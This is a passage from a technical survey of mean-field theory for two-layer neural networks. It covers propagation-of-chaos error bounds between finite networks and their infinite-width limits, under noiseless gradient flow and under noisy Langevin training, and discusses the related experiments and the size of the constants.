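$$dW^i_t=(1+t)^{-\alpha}\Big(b(W^i_t,\mu^N_t)\,dt+\sqrt{h/M}\;\Sigma^{1/2}(W^i_t,\mu^N_t)\,dB^i_t\Big),$$

where b is the mean velocity of a neuron, including any weight penalty, and the $B^i$ are independent Brownian motions. The output weights stay fixed, and the activation must be smooth, but the loss need not be the squared loss.

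For β < 1 the limit has no noise. Let $\bar W^i$ be the partner of neuron i in the synchronous coupling. For any k neurons,

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sup_{t\le T}\sum_{i=1}^k|W^i_t-\bar W^i_t|^2\Big]\le C_{k,T}\Big(\frac{N^{-(1-\beta)/(1-\alpha)}}{M}+\frac1N\Big).$$

The first term is the variance of the gradient noise, which is absent from the limit. The second is the usual sampling error. The noise term is no larger than 1/N when β ≤ α, or when the batch is large enough. Because the supremum over time is inside the expectation, the neurons' entire paths become independent.

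For β = 1, h does not depend on N, so the noise remains as N grows and the limit is a McKean–Vlasov equation with a Brownian motion term. The squared distance to this limit is at most $C_{k,T}/N$. The noisy limit becomes the noiseless one as γ → 0 or M → ∞.

The table shows the bracket in the bound for N = 10,000, M = 100, γ = 1 and α = 0.

| β | Steps per unit of time | Noise term | Noise term + 1/N | Limit |
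|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000101 | noiseless |
| 0.5 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | noiseless |
| 0.75 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.0011 | noiseless |
| 1 | 1 | none, since the limit has the same noise | 0.0001 | noisy |

The constant in front of the bracket is much larger than these numbers. The general theorem behind both results gives it explicitly, including a factor that is the exponential of a multiple of (1+T)². With T = 1, β = 1 and all the regularity constants equal to 1, the bound on the squared error of one neuron is about 10⁵⁸/N. The theorem therefore establishes the power of N but gives no useful error bound for any real network.

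The model also differs from stochastic gradient descent, where all neurons see the same batch, by giving each neuron its own Brownian motion. This difference matters at β = 1. Take linear neurons with one input weight, standard normal inputs x, labels y = cx, batches of one example and initial weights with mean zero. In a wide network the first step adds about γcx² to every weight, with the same x for all of them. Any two weights then have covariance of about 2γ²c², however wide the network is, so the weights are not chaotic. For β < 1 the shared steps shrink as N grows and this dependence disappears. De Bortoli and colleagues derive the model only informally and leave the extension to the discrete algorithm to future work.

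### What the experiments measured

De Bortoli and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on MNIST with the cross-entropy loss, using α = 0, M = 100, γ = 1 and T = 100. They plotted histograms of one coordinate of the neurons' input weights for increasing N. The histograms stabilized for every β, with one limiting shape for β = 0.5 and 0.75 and another for β = 1. With β = 1 and 10,000 neurons, reducing γ gave the same shape as for β < 1. These plots support the existence of the two limits, even though ReLU isn't smooth enough for the theorems, but they don't measure how the error decreases with N.

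To isolate the gradient noise, they gave all the weights of a network with a million neurons the same starting value and trained it seven times. With β = 0.75, the first weight ended at the same value in every run. With β = 1, it ended at different values, so the noise survives at this width. The experiment can't show that neurons become independent, because neurons that start out identical stay identical within a run.

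The last experiment compared accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with γ = 0.1 and T = 10,000.

| Neurons | Test accuracy, β = 0.75 | Test accuracy, β = 1 | Training accuracy, β = 0.75 | Training accuracy, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 55.5% | 56.5% | 100% | 97.2% |
| 10,000 | 56.0% | 56.5% | 100% | 97.2% |
| 50,000 | 56.7% | 57.7% | 100% | 99% |

De Bortoli and colleagues attribute the gain of up to one point to a regularizing effect of the noise. But for the same T, their formula for h gives 100,000 steps for the runs with β = 1 and between 840,000 and 1.5 million for those with β = 0.75. The shorter training at β = 1 could also explain the lower training accuracy and part of the gain.

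### Following the limit and reaching a low loss

A network can follow its limit closely and still learn badly. In 2018, Mei and colleagues trained a network of 800 neurons, with an activation that first falls and then rises, to tell apart two Gaussian distributions in 320 dimensions with the same mean and different variances. Two runs differed only in the scale of the initial weights. One reached a low loss, and the other converged to a high one. The limit equation predicted the loss curves of both runs well.

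Chizat and Bach's main theorems show that if the limit flow converges, it converges to a global minimum of the loss. One condition is that a neuron's output scales in a regular way with its weights, for instance in proportion to its output weight. The initial distribution must also be spread out enough. For sigmoid neurons it suffices, up to technical conditions, that the output weights start at zero and the input weights cover the whole space. A finite set of neurons can't cover the whole space, so the theorem applies directly only to the limit. It also gives no bound on how long convergence takes.

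A guarantee for a finite network combines both halves. At time T,

$$R_N(T)-R_{\min}=\big(R_N(T)-R(T)\big)+\big(R(T)-R_{\min}\big),$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest loss that the limit can reach. The first bracket measures closeness to the limit, and the second measures how far the limit has converged. Under gradient flow the loss of the finite network never increases. If both brackets are small at a single time T, the loss therefore stays low afterwards, even if the neurons later drift away from the limit. Chizat and Bach accordingly obtain convergence to the minimum as N and t go to infinity together, at any relative speed, but no value of N for a given accuracy. In one of their experiments with two-dimensional inputs and labels from a network of four ReLU neurons, training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and 100.

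Convergence requires a long training time, but the bound on the first bracket contains the factor $e^{CT}$, which grows with T. Mei and colleagues' 2018 theorem for noisy gradient descent guarantees a loss close to the minimum if the width is at least of order $e^{CT}D$, but their proof suggests that T can be exponential in D. With D = 10, T = e¹⁰ and all constants equal to 1, this width is more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ neurons.

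### Which targets a short training time covers

Bounds with a factor $e^{CT}$ are useful when the limit learns the target in a time that does not grow with the input dimension d. Mei and colleagues gave an example in 2019, where the task is again to separate two centred Gaussians, but the variances now differ only in an unknown subspace containing a fixed fraction of the dimensions. For a bounded, piecewise linear activation and suitable initial weights, the limit comes close to the optimum in a time independent of d. A network with a constant number of neurons then does the same, using a number of examples proportional to d. The 2018 bound required the number of neurons to be proportional to d.

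The bounds still work if the training time is of order log d, because $e^{C\log d}=d^C$ is only a power of d. *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (Glasgow, Wu and Bruna, 2025) cites certain quartic polynomials as targets with training times of this order.

Many other targets take longer. In a single-index model, the label is g(u·x) for Gaussian inputs x, an unknown unit vector u and a fixed function g. A random unit weight vector w has an overlap s = w·u of only about 1/√d with u. Training increases s at a rate of roughly $s^{q-1}$, where q, the information exponent of g, is the lowest positive degree in the Hermite expansion of g. For q = 1, the overlap grows at constant speed and reaches order one in constant time. For q = 2, it grows exponentially and reaches order one in a time of order log d. For q ≥ 3, the neuron hardly moves at first,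 and reaching order one takes a time that is a power of d.

If the error is at most $e^T/\sqrt N$, the width N needed to guarantee a given error grows exponentially with the training time T. In dimension d = 100, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 takes a width of about 74,000 for T = 1, 10⁸ for T = log d and 10⁹¹ for T = d.

This is a weakness of the proof method for these targets and does not show that a finite network leaves its limit so quickly. Mei and colleagues did not expect to improve the exponential under their general assumptions, which allow unstable dynamics, but it can be avoided with more structure. Glasgow and colleagues prove that a number of neurons polynomial in d suffices for single-index models with information exponent at least 4, throughout a training time also polynomial in d. Glasgow and Bruna's 2026 paper goes further, with weak bounds that are uniform in time.

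## Can a finite network follow the limit through long training without added noise?

The exponential bounds of the last section assume that every neuron's error always grows at the fastest rate possible for any neuron. Proving a better bound requires finding where errors grow and what shrinks them.

### The error equation

Let $\Delta^i=W^i-\bar W^i$ be the gap between neuron i of a two-layer network and its partner in the synchronous coupling. Training is gradient flow on the squared loss, and only the input weights train. Write $f_t$ for the output of the infinitely wide network at time t, and $f^*(x)$ for the best possible prediction, which is the mean label at the input x. Glasgow and colleagues expand the growth of the gap to first order, and Glasgow and Bruna make the last term more precise:

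$$\frac{d\Delta^i}{dt}\approx D_i\,\Delta^i-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N H_{ij}\,\Delta^j-\mathbb E\big[\xi(x)\,\sigma'(\bar W^i\cdot x)\,x\big].$$

The neglected terms are smaller, for instance quadratic in the gaps. The matrix

$$D_i=\mathbb E\big[(f^*(x)-f_t(x))\,\sigma''(\bar W^i\cdot x)\,xx^\top\big]$$

is the local Hessian, the derivative of a neuron's velocity with respect to its own position. Where the loss curves downwards around the neuron, as on a ridge, $D_i$ has a positive eigenvalue and a small gap grows. The interaction Hessian

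$$H_{ij}=\mathbb E\big[\sigma'(\bar W^i\cdot x)\,\sigma'(\bar W^j\cdot x)\,xx^\top\big]$$

gives the push on neuron i from a gap at neuron j. Finally, ξ(x) is the output of a network made of the N partners, minus $f_t(x)$. The partners are independent, so ξ(x) is of order 1/√N. Without this sampling error all the gaps would stay at zero.

The interaction term damps the gaps. Let

$$Y(x)=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\sigma'(\bar W^j\cdot x)\,x\cdot\Delta^j$$

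be the change in output that the gaps cause, to first order. The last two terms of the error equation then add up to $-\mathbb E[(Y(x)+\xi(x))\,\sigma'(\bar W^i\cdot x)\,x]$, and Y + ξ is the whole difference between the outputs of the finite network and its limit. These two terms are therefore gradient descent on the output difference. If we multiply the interaction term by $\Delta^i$ and average over the neurons, we get $-\mathbb E[Y(x)^2]$, which is never positive. This is what it means for H to be positive semi-definite.

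For the linear neurons of the first section, with standard normal inputs, D is zero and every $H_{ij}$ is the identity. Let v be the average of the partners minus the mean of the limit law. The vector v stays constant because the partners keep their relative positions. Every neuron then has the same gap from its partner, $-(1-e^{-t})v$, and the output difference is $e^{-t}\,v\cdot x$. With 10,000 neurons in 100 dimensions and a standard normal start, v has length about 0.1. By t = 5, training has moved every neuron about 0.1 away from its partner, and this movement corrects the sampling error, reducing the typical output difference from 0.1 to 0.0007.

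### How much a slow escape amplifies errors

The local Hessian caused the difficulty with the single-index targets in the last section. For those targets, a neuron's overlap s with the unknown direction starts at about 1/√d and grows at a rate of roughly $s^{q-1}$, where q is the information exponent.

With q = 4 and d = 100, the neuron follows s′ = s³ starting from s = 0.1 and reaches s = 1 at time 49.5. The slope of the velocity is 3s², which is at most 3, so Grönwall's inequality bounds the growth of a small error in the starting point by a factor of $e^{3\times49.5}$, about 10⁶⁴. But for a neuron moving along a line with velocity v(s), the exact factor is $v(s_t)/v(s_0)$, here $(1/0.1)^3=1{,}000$. It is much smaller than the bound because the neuron moves fast where the slope is large and so spends little time there.

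Glasgow and colleagues call this property self-concordance, meaning that the local Hessian is at most a constant times the velocity divided by s. The amplification is then at most about $(s_t/s_0)^{q-1}$, or $d^{(q-1)/2}$ for a typical neuron, which is polynomial in d even though the training time is also polynomial in d. Neurons that start much closer to s = 0 are not a problem when q ≥ 3, because they don't escape during the run. For q = 2 the velocity is proportional to s, so over a long run even a neuron that starts exponentially close to zero may escape, and its gap then grows exponentially.

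### Targets made of finitely many neurons

Gaps can also spread through the interaction term. One neuron's gap grows a thousandfold as the neuron escapes, and part of that gap passes to a neuron that has not yet escaped, where it may grow a thousandfold again. Each neuron amplifies its own gap at most polynomially, but the gap can grow exponentially over the whole chain.

The theorem of Glasgow and colleagues excludes such chains. It concerns neurons that stay on the unit sphere and a target that is itself an average of a few "teacher" neurons. Besides regularity of the activation and the data, it has three main conditions:

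- Stability. A small shift in a limiting neuron's position at one time must change its later position by at most a polynomial factor in d and the training time T. In addition, the gap that one neuron passes on, averaged over the neurons still far from every teacher, must be at most of order 1/T per unit of time. Over the whole run it then adds up to order one.
- Local strong convexity. Near a teacher neuron the limit must pull neurons towards the teacher, at a rate proportional to the root mean square error of the limiting network.
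- Symmetry. Some rotation that leaves the whole problem unchanged must carry any teacher neuron to any other. This holds for orthogonal teachers, for any two teachers and for teachers evenly spaced on a circle.

The proof tracks the mean size of the gaps plus the length of the average gap, because the mean size alone can rise even near convergence. Suppose all the neurons have reached one teacher, a tenth of them have the same gap of length 1, and the rest have none. The interaction pushes every neuron in the direction opposite to that gap at speed 0.1. This shrinks the gap for one tenth of the neurons and creates one for the other nine tenths, so the mean size rises at a rate of 0.08. But the length of the average gap falls at a rate of 0.1, so the sum decreases.

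The resulting quantity Φ satisfies an inequality of the form

$$\frac{d\Phi}{dt}\le-a\,\Phi+\frac bT\int_0^t\Phi(r)\,dr+\text{sampling errors}.$$

Without local strong convexity, a is zero and Φ may grow by a factor of about $e^{\sqrt{bT}}$ by time T, which is e¹⁰⁰ for b = 1 and T = 10,000. With a > 0 and T large, the factor is about $e^{b/a}$, regardless of T. However, a is proportional to the limiting network's remaining error δ at time T, so this factor grows exponentially in 1/δ, and the result does not extend to all time.

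Up to time T, the mean gap is at most a polynomial in d and t, divided by min(√N, √n), where n is the number of training examples. The paper states this as a bound on the $W_1$ distance between the network's weights and the limit law, but the proof bounds the mean gap to the partners. The two differ even at time zero, when every gap is zero but N random points on the sphere are at $W_1$ distance about $N^{-1/(d-1)}$ from the uniform law.

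For single-index targets, the paper verifies these conditions when the activation equals the target function and is an even polynomial with nonnegative Hermite coefficients and information exponent q ≥ 4. The inputs are Gaussian and the neurons start uniformly on the sphere. The limiting network reaches a squared error of δ² in time at most of order $d^{(q-2)/2}\delta^{-(q-1)}$. If d is large enough for the given δ, a finite network with at least $d^{13q}$ neurons, trained on at least $d^{11q}$ examples, reaches 3δ² in the same time.

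These powers are large. For q = 4 and d = 100, the theorem requires 10¹⁰⁴ neurons, whereas the exponential bound from the last section requires 10⁹¹ at T = d. With all constants equal to one, the polynomial bound is smaller only above d ≈ 120. It still changes what one can prove about learning, because the number of examples grows like a power of d that depends on q. In the neural tangent kernel regime, that power is set by the degree of the polynomial being learned, which can be much larger than q.

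### Simulations that looked for a failure

Glasgow and colleagues also trained networks of 4,096 to 32,768 neurons on six targets, most in 32 or 64 dimensions, and compared each with a network of 65,536 neurons that stood in for the limit. Each smaller network started with a subset of the largest network's neurons and trained on the same data in the same order, so each of its neurons could be matched to one in the largest network. Several targets violate the theorem's conditions. In one, the target function differs from the activation, in another, the teachers form a whole circle, and a third is the parity of four ±1 inputs.

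For every target, the squared output difference fell at least as fast as 1/N, and for a given width it decreased almost steadily during training. The gaps between neurons and their partners also shrank with width, but grew roughly linearly with time. The linear-neuron example shows the same contrast between outputs and positions. The paper describes these runs as a search for a target for which propagation of chaos fails, and reports finding none.

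The nested design makes the error appear to fall slightly faster with N than it does. At the start, the squared output difference between a network of N neurons and the 65,536-neuron network that contains it is proportional to 1/N − 1/65,536, which is 94% of 1/N for 4,096 neurons but only half of it for 32,768. The runs also did not vary d and T enough to show how the error depends on them, so polynomial dependence remains a conjecture for the targets outside the theorem.

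### When the limit learns faster than any feasible network

Glasgow and colleagues describe how the approximation can fail if the weights are not restricted to the sphere and can grow, or if the output weights also train. This can happen with a single-index target with q ≥ 3 and a homogeneous activation, one whose output scales as a power of the weights, like ReLU. A neuron that starts with an overlap above $d^{-1/q}$, rather than the typical $d^{-1/2}$, can then grow exponentially in size. Such neurons are exponentially rare, but the infinitely wide network contains them, and after a time of order $d^{(q-2)/q}$ they are large enough to represent the target. A network of polynomial width has no such neurons and needs a time of order $d^{(q-2)/2}$ to represent the target.

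For q = 4 and d = 10,000, the two times are about 100 and 10,000, ignoring constants. An overlap of $d^{-1/4}=0.1$ is ten standard deviations from zero, so about one neuron in 10²³ starts with an overlap that large. For fixed d and t, the finite network still converges to the limit as N grows, but it gets close only at widths too large to train.

### Using the decay of the loss

The factor $f^*(x)-f_t(x)$ in the local Hessian suggests another way to control errors. Let ℓ(t) be its mean square, the excess loss of the limiting network. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of $D_i$ is at most $C\sqrt{\ell(t)}$, with C depending on the activation and the data. As the limit learns, the amplification switches itself off, whatever the landscape looks like near the optimum. Up to time t, the local Hessian can amplify a gap by at most

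$$\exp\Big(C\int_0^t\sqrt{\ell(r)}\,dr\Big).$$

If ℓ(t) falls like $t^{-c}$ with c > 2, the integral stays finite. Glasgow and Bruna use this to prove their theorem. The table shows the amplification after time 1, with C = 1 and $\ell(t)=t^{-c}$, next to the rate they prove for the squared output gap.

| Decay exponent c | Amplification by t = 100 | Amplification by t = 10,000 | Proven rate for all time |
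|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 10⁷ | 10⁸⁶ | none |
| 2 | 100 | 10,000 | $N^{-1/8}$ |
| 3 | 6.0 | 7.2 | $N^{-1/2}$ |
| 6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | $N^{-1}$ |

At c = 2, the power of N is 1/(3 + 5C), so it depends on the constant.

### Positions that drift while the output stays close

Bounded amplification is not enough for a uniform bound, because the sampling error ξ does not vanish when the loss does. It keeps acting on the neurons, and the simplest estimate allows the gaps to grow like t/√N. Two toy examples in Glasgow and Bruna, which use the error equation near convergence with D = 0 and constant H and ξ, show that the gaps can be large and that the output can still be close to the limit.

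Consider a single direction in which the neurons can move, and let λ be the corresponding eigenvalue of H. A displacement x in this direction changes the output by √λ x. The push is the gradient of an output error, so it is also proportional to √λ. With ε for the size of ξ, the largest possible push gives

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-\lambda x+\varepsilon\sqrt\lambda,\qquad x(t)=\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt\lambda}\,(1-e^{-\lambda t}).$$

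With ε = 0.01, the displacement x tends to 0.01 for λ = 1 and to 10 for λ = 10⁻⁶, where it takes a time of about a million. The change in output, √λ x, never exceeds ε in either case, so neurons drift far only in directions where their position has little effect on the output.

For any single λ, the drift eventually stops. If the limiting weights are spread over a region, H generally has infinitely many eigenvalues that accumulate at zero, and the total drift may then never stop. In the toy system, the total drift can't exceed about 0.64 ε√t. Glasgow and Bruna infer that a strong bound for all time may be impossible for such targets, but that a weak bound on the output is still possible. The toy system does not settle the question for Wasserstein distance, because neurons can drift away from their own partners while the two distributions of neurons stay close.

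### The uniform bound

The full proof must also control the terms that the first-order equation leaves out. If the gaps grow like t/√N, the accumulated quadratic terms are of order t³/N. They stay below the sampling error 1/√N until t reaches about $N^{1/6}$, which is 10 for a million neurons.

After that time, call it t*, the proof no longer follows the neurons. Since neither network's loss can increase under gradient flow, both outputs stay close to $f^*$, and hence to each other. With ‖·‖ for the root mean square over inputs and $f_{N,t}$ for the output of the finite network, every t ≥ t* satisfies

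$$\|f_{N,t}-f_t\|\le\|f_{N,t^*}-f_{t^*}\|+2\sqrt{\ell(t^*)} .$$

The excess loss at $t^*=N^{1/6}$ is $N^{-c/6}$, and this gives the rate in the theorem. Suppose that ℓ(t) is at most 1 up to a burn-in time B ≥ 1 and at most $(t+1-B)^{-c}$ afterwards, with c > 2. Then for large enough N, with high probability over the starting weights, Glasgow and Bruna prove that

$$\sup_{t\ge0}\|f_{N,t}-f_t\|^2\lesssim\Big(\frac{e^{20C(B+c/(c-2))}\,d}{N}\Big)^{\min(c,6)/6},$$

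up to logarithms and a factor that depends on C. The theorem needs no noise, no convexity near the optimum and no finite set of teachers.

The constant is far too large for practical use. With C = B = 1 and c = 6, the exponential is about 5 × 10²¹, so the bound falls below one only when the width exceeds that number times d. The constant also grows without limit as c approaches 2. A burn-in of order log d contributes a power of d, but a burn-in that is a power of d makes the bound exponential in d. The new theorem therefore does not replace the 2025 one for single-index targets with q ≥ 4, where the limiting network's loss takes a long time to start falling.

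The theorem extends to gradient descent with step size h on n fixed examples. For loss decay with c > 2, the finite sample adds an error of order $(d/n)^{1/4}$ to the squared output gap, and the step size adds one of order √h, again with large constants. If the weights can leave the sphere, the activation must be smooth and grow at most linearly, which allows a smoothed ReLU. Glasgow and Bruna believe the result also holds when the output weights train, and they sketch why. The weights of the limiting network grow at a rate of at most $C\sqrt{\ell(t)}$ times their size, so they stay bounded if the integral of √ℓ is finite. The failure described above is consistent with this, because the loss there stays high for a time that grows with d, so the integral also grows with d.

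### Does the loss decay fast enough?

Under the theorem, the answer for finite width depends on a property of the limit, so Glasgow and Bruna tested that property numerically. To approximate the infinite network, they trained both layers of a ReLU network with 32,768 neurons on 1,024 examples, with step size 0.1 up to time 512. The target depended on one coordinate of the input and had one of four levels of smoothness, γ = 1, 2, 4 or 8. They plotted the loss and the running integral of its square root.

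In 128 dimensions the integral levelled off for all four targets, at higher values for the rougher ones. In two dimensions it levelled off for the smoother targets but not for γ = 1. This agrees with a theorem they cite for a variant of the two-dimensional problem, which gives a local decay of $t^{-(\gamma+1)}$. For γ = 1 the decay is t⁻², the borderline rate at which the integral grows like log t. They also solved the limit equation on a grid for neurons on an ordinary sphere. The decay was fast enough for smooth target distributions but not for a singular one, although the loss still converged to zero in that case.

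These experiments test the condition on the loss and don't measure the gap between a finite network and its limit. They use ReLU, which lies outside the theorem's assumptions, and train the output weights, for which there is only a sketch of a proof. A finite run also can't show that an integral converges. In the borderline case, doubling the training time adds only a constant amount to the integral, which is easy to miss on a plot.

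### Width first or time first

An earlier result took the two limits in the opposite order. In *A Dynamical Central Limit Theorem for Shallow Neural Networks*, Chen, Rotskoff and colleagues (2020) multiply the output gap by √N and let N go to infinity at a fixed time, which gives a random function that evolves with t. They then let t grow. In several settings, the mean square of this function stays bounded by the resampling error, the variance from drawing fresh neurons from the final law. The mean square goes to zero if the limiting network fits the training data exactly. The linear neurons behave this way, since their rescaled gap is $e^{-t}$ times its starting value.

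The order of the limits matters because the first limit removes every term that is small compared with 1/√N, however fast it grows with t. Suppose the gap were 1/√N + t³/N. Multiplied by √N, it tends to 1 at every fixed t, so taking the limit in width and then in time gives 1. But with a million neurons at t = 100, the second term is 1 and the first is 0.001. Glasgow and Bruna fix N and then bound the gap at all times at once, so they have to estimate the quadratic terms.

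This requires the loss to fall faster. By their account, their theorem needs the loss to fall like t⁻⁶ for a gap of order 1/√N, while Chen and colleagues need t⁻⁴. Chen and colleagues' bound applies to time averages of the rescaled error and contains the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the interaction Hessian at the end of training, which can be tiny when there are many examples. The newer bound does not depend on that eigenvalue.

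### Losses that fall slowly

Many learning problems don't meet the condition c ≥ 2. Glasgow and Bruna point to scaling laws, the empirical power laws by which a model's loss falls with more data, parameters or training, as evidence that slower decay is common. With slower decay, the proof requires very wide networks. For c = 1, the limit reaches an excess loss of 0.01 at t = 100, and offsetting the amplification in the table would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ neurons. It reaches 0.0001 at t = 10,000, which would take about 10¹⁷⁶ neurons. For c < 2, the required width grows exponentially in a power of the inverse loss.

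It is unknown whether real networks drift away from the limit in such cases. The local Hessian can amplify a gap at the full rate $C\sqrt{\ell(t)}$ only if the neuron stays on the most unstable part of the landscape throughout training and its gap points in the worst direction. The estimate also ignores any damping by the interaction. Glasgow and Bruna leave open whether one can weaken the condition or find a target with slow decay for which a finite network fails to follow its limit.

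## What does adding noise to training change?

Without noise, the proofs require the limiting network's loss to fall quickly. If every neuron's update includes fresh Gaussian noise, a log-Sobolev inequality can replace that condition, and it holds for any network with bounded neurons and weight decay. However, its constant can be extremely small, and much of the work since 2022 concerns how this affects the bounds.

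### The objective

Let $R(\mu)=\frac12\mathbb E[(f_\mu(x)-y)^2]$ be the loss of a network whose weight vectors have law μ. Noisy training with weight decay minimizes

$$\mathcal L(\mu)=R(\mu)+\kappa\int|w|^2\mu(dw)+\lambda\int\log\mu(w)\,\mu(dw).$$

Here κ is the weight decay strength and λ is the noise strength. The last integral is the negative entropy of μ. It is large when the neurons concentrate in a small region, so minimising it favours spread-out laws.

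The loss is convex along mixtures of two laws, a property called flat convexity. The weight penalty is linear in μ and the negative entropy is strictly convex, so $\mathcal L$ has at most one minimizer μ*. This rules out the competing equilibria of the double-well system, and the uniform bounds below hold for any λ > 0.

Displacement convexity is convexity along paths that move particles, which differs from convexity along mixtures of laws. Chen, Ren and Wang (2022), in *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics*, show that if a pair potential is continuous, bounded and even, the interaction energy has both properties only when the potential is constant. They also explain that network losses generally lack displacement convexity, because it would make a smooth loss convex in the N weight vectors, which nonlinear activations prevent.

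### The dynamics and the proximal Gibbs law

Define the potential

$$V_\mu(w)=\mathbb E\big[(f_\mu(x)-y)\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\big]+\kappa|w|^2 ,$$

which is the rate at which the first two terms of $\mathcal L$ change, up to a constant, when one adds a little mass at w. With step size h, each neuron follows

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i-h\,\nabla V_{\mu^N}(w_i)+\sqrt{2\lambda h}\;\xi_i ,$$

where the $\xi_i$ are independent standard normal vectors, new at every step. As h → 0 and N → ∞, this becomes the mean-field Langevin dynamics

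$$dW_t=-\nabla V_{\mu_t}(W_t)\,dt+\sqrt{2\lambda}\,dB_t,\qquad \mu_t=\text{the law of }W_t .$$

If we freeze μ in the potential, a neuron performs ordinary Langevin dynamics. Its stationary law $\hat\mu$, called the proximal Gibbs law of μ, has density proportional to $e^{-V_\mu/\lambda}$. The minimizer μ* is its own proximal Gibbs law.

The main assumption is that $\hat\mu$ satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, $H(\nu|\hat\mu)\le\frac1{2\alpha}I(\nu|\hat\mu)$, with the same α for every μ. (The constant η used earlier is 1/(2α), so a large α is good.) Along the dynamics the objective falls at the rate

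$$\frac d{dt}\mathcal L(\mu_t)=-\lambda^2\,I(\mu_t|\hat\mu_t),$$

and flat convexity gives $\mathcal L(\mu)-\mathcal L(\mu^*)\le\lambda H(\mu|\hat\mu)$. Putting the three together,

$$\mathcal L(\mu_t)-\mathcal L(\mu^*)\le e^{-2\alpha\lambda t}\big(\mathcal L(\mu_0)-\mathcal L(\mu^*)\big).$$

Nitanda's *Improved Particle Approximation Error for Mean Field Neural Networks* (2024) traces this result, which concerns infinite width, to two papers from 2022, one of them by Lénaïc Chizat. *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (2022) also bounded the error from finite steps, but for finite width it only cited the bound of Mei and colleagues, which grows exponentially with time.

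### Why the particle error stops growing

With N neurons, the noisy algorithm in continuous time is ordinary Langevin dynamics for all the weights together. Write $P^N$ for their joint law and measure progress by

$$G(P^N)=\mathbb E\Big[R(\mu^N)+\kappa\int|w|^2\,d\mu^N\Big]+\frac\lambda N\int\log P^N\,dP^N-\mathcal L(\mu^*).$$

This gap is useful because it equals a sum of two nonnegative terms,

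$$G(P^N)=\frac\lambda N\,H\big(P^N|\,(\mu^*)^{\otimes N}\big)+\frac12\,\mathbb E\big[(f_{\mu^N}(x)-f_{\mu^*}(x))^2\big].$$

A small gap means that the neurons are nearly independent draws from μ* and that the network's output is close to the optimal one.

To make the gap decay, hold all neurons but one fixed. The free neuron has a stationary law close to the proximal Gibbs law of the others, because a single neuron changes the empirical measure only by 1/N. Applying the one-neuron log-Sobolev inequality to each neuron in turn, and adding up, gives an inequality with an extra term:

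$$G(P^N)\le\frac\delta N+\frac{\lambda}{2\alpha N}\,I(P^N|P^N_\infty),$$

where $P^N_\infty$ is the stationary law of the N neurons. Since the gap falls at the rate $\lambda^2I/N$, it follows that

$$G(P^N_t)\le\frac\delta N+e^{-2\alpha\lambda t}\,G(P^N_0).$$

Time appears only in a decaying factor. The argument does not require the joint law of all N neurons to satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality with a constant independent of N, a condition that is hard to check when the interaction is strong.

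### The first bounds

Chen, Ren and Wang proved a bound of this kind for λ = 1, with δ depending on α. If we accept half the decay rate and N is large, their theorem says that the entropy of all N neurons relative to independent draws from μ* eventually falls to at most about

$$d\,\Big(\frac{10L}\alpha+\frac{6L^2}{\alpha^2}\Big),$$

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the drift as a function of the law, in $W_1$. This doesn't grow with N, and by subadditivity k neurons have entropy of order k/N.

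The total can't vanish in general. A counterexample is a variant of the earlier Gaussian example in which the average returns to zero faster than the individual particles do.

The results above compare the neurons with the end point μ*. Propagation of chaos in the usual sense compares them with $\mu_t$ at the same time t, and the proven rate in N is slower for this comparison. For short times, the proof uses synchronous coupling, which in more than four dimensions bounds the squared $W_2$ distance per neuron by about $e^{Ct}N^{-2/d}$. For long times, the law of the neurons and $\mu_t$ are both close to μ*, and this squared distance is at most about $e^{-rt}+1/N$ for some r > 0. The combined bound is largest at the time when the two bounds cross, which gives a bound of order $N^{-\gamma}$ uniformly in time, with $\gamma=2r/(d(C+r))$. For d = 10 and C = r = 1, γ is 0.1, and the bound for a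 million neurons is about 0.25. Training results mostly use the comparison with μ*, which doesn't have this slower rate.

A 2023 paper by Suzuki, Nitanda and Wu proved a weak bound in continuous time. According to Arnese and Lacker, the squared error of a smooth function of the empirical measure is of order 1/N for all time, but the weight penalty must grow faster than |w|². Chen, Ren and Wang explain that this stronger penalty keeps the ratio between the densities of $\mu_t$ and μ* bounded, but the constants then depend on the dimension. Their own result needs only the ordinary quadratic penalty.

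Neither result covers an algorithm one can run, with finite steps and gradients from a few examples. Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda (2023), in *Convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, do. With batches of M examples, the gap after j steps is at most

$$e^{-\alpha\lambda hj/2}\,G_0+C\Big(\frac{\lambda h+h^2}{\lambda\alpha}+\frac1{\lambda\alpha M}+\frac{1+\lambda/\alpha}N\Big).$$

The terms in the bracket come from the step size, the batches and the width. The batch term does not shrink with the step size, because the simplest estimate ignores the cancellation between errors at different steps. If the gradients are smoother, the proof can use that cancellation, and the term is multiplied by a factor of order $h+\sqrt{\lambda h}$. For λ = 0.01 and h = 0.0001 this factor is about 0.001, so the batches can be much smaller.

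Reducing the step-size error to ε requires a step size h of order αε and about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(\lambda\alpha^2\varepsilon)$ steps. For a fixed training set of n examples, Suzuki and colleagues also analyze an algorithm that computes the full gradient only occasionally and uses it to correct small-batch gradients. This reduces the number of gradient evaluations by a factor of at least about √n compared with full-gradient training.

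*Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for kinetic mean field Langevin dynamics* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) covers training with momentum, where the noise acts only on the neurons' velocities. They again get convergence at a rate that doesn't depend on N, up to a small error, and uniform bounds in Wasserstein distance and entropy.

### How small the constant is

Suppose that the activation and the labels take values between 0 and 1. The part of $V_\mu$ that comes from the loss then varies by at most 1 over all weight vectors. Without it, the proximal Gibbs law would be Gaussian with α = 2κ/λ. The Holley–Stroock lemma states that adding a bounded function to the exponent of a density lowers α at most by the exponential of that function's oscillation, meaning its largest value minus its smallest. If the loss part of the potential has oscillation B, this gives

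$$\alpha\ge\frac{2\kappa}\lambda\,e^{-B/\lambda}.$$

For B = 1 and λ = 0.05, the exponential factor is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The early bounds give a particle error of order λ/(αN) when α is small, so weak noise seemed to require exponentially wide networks.

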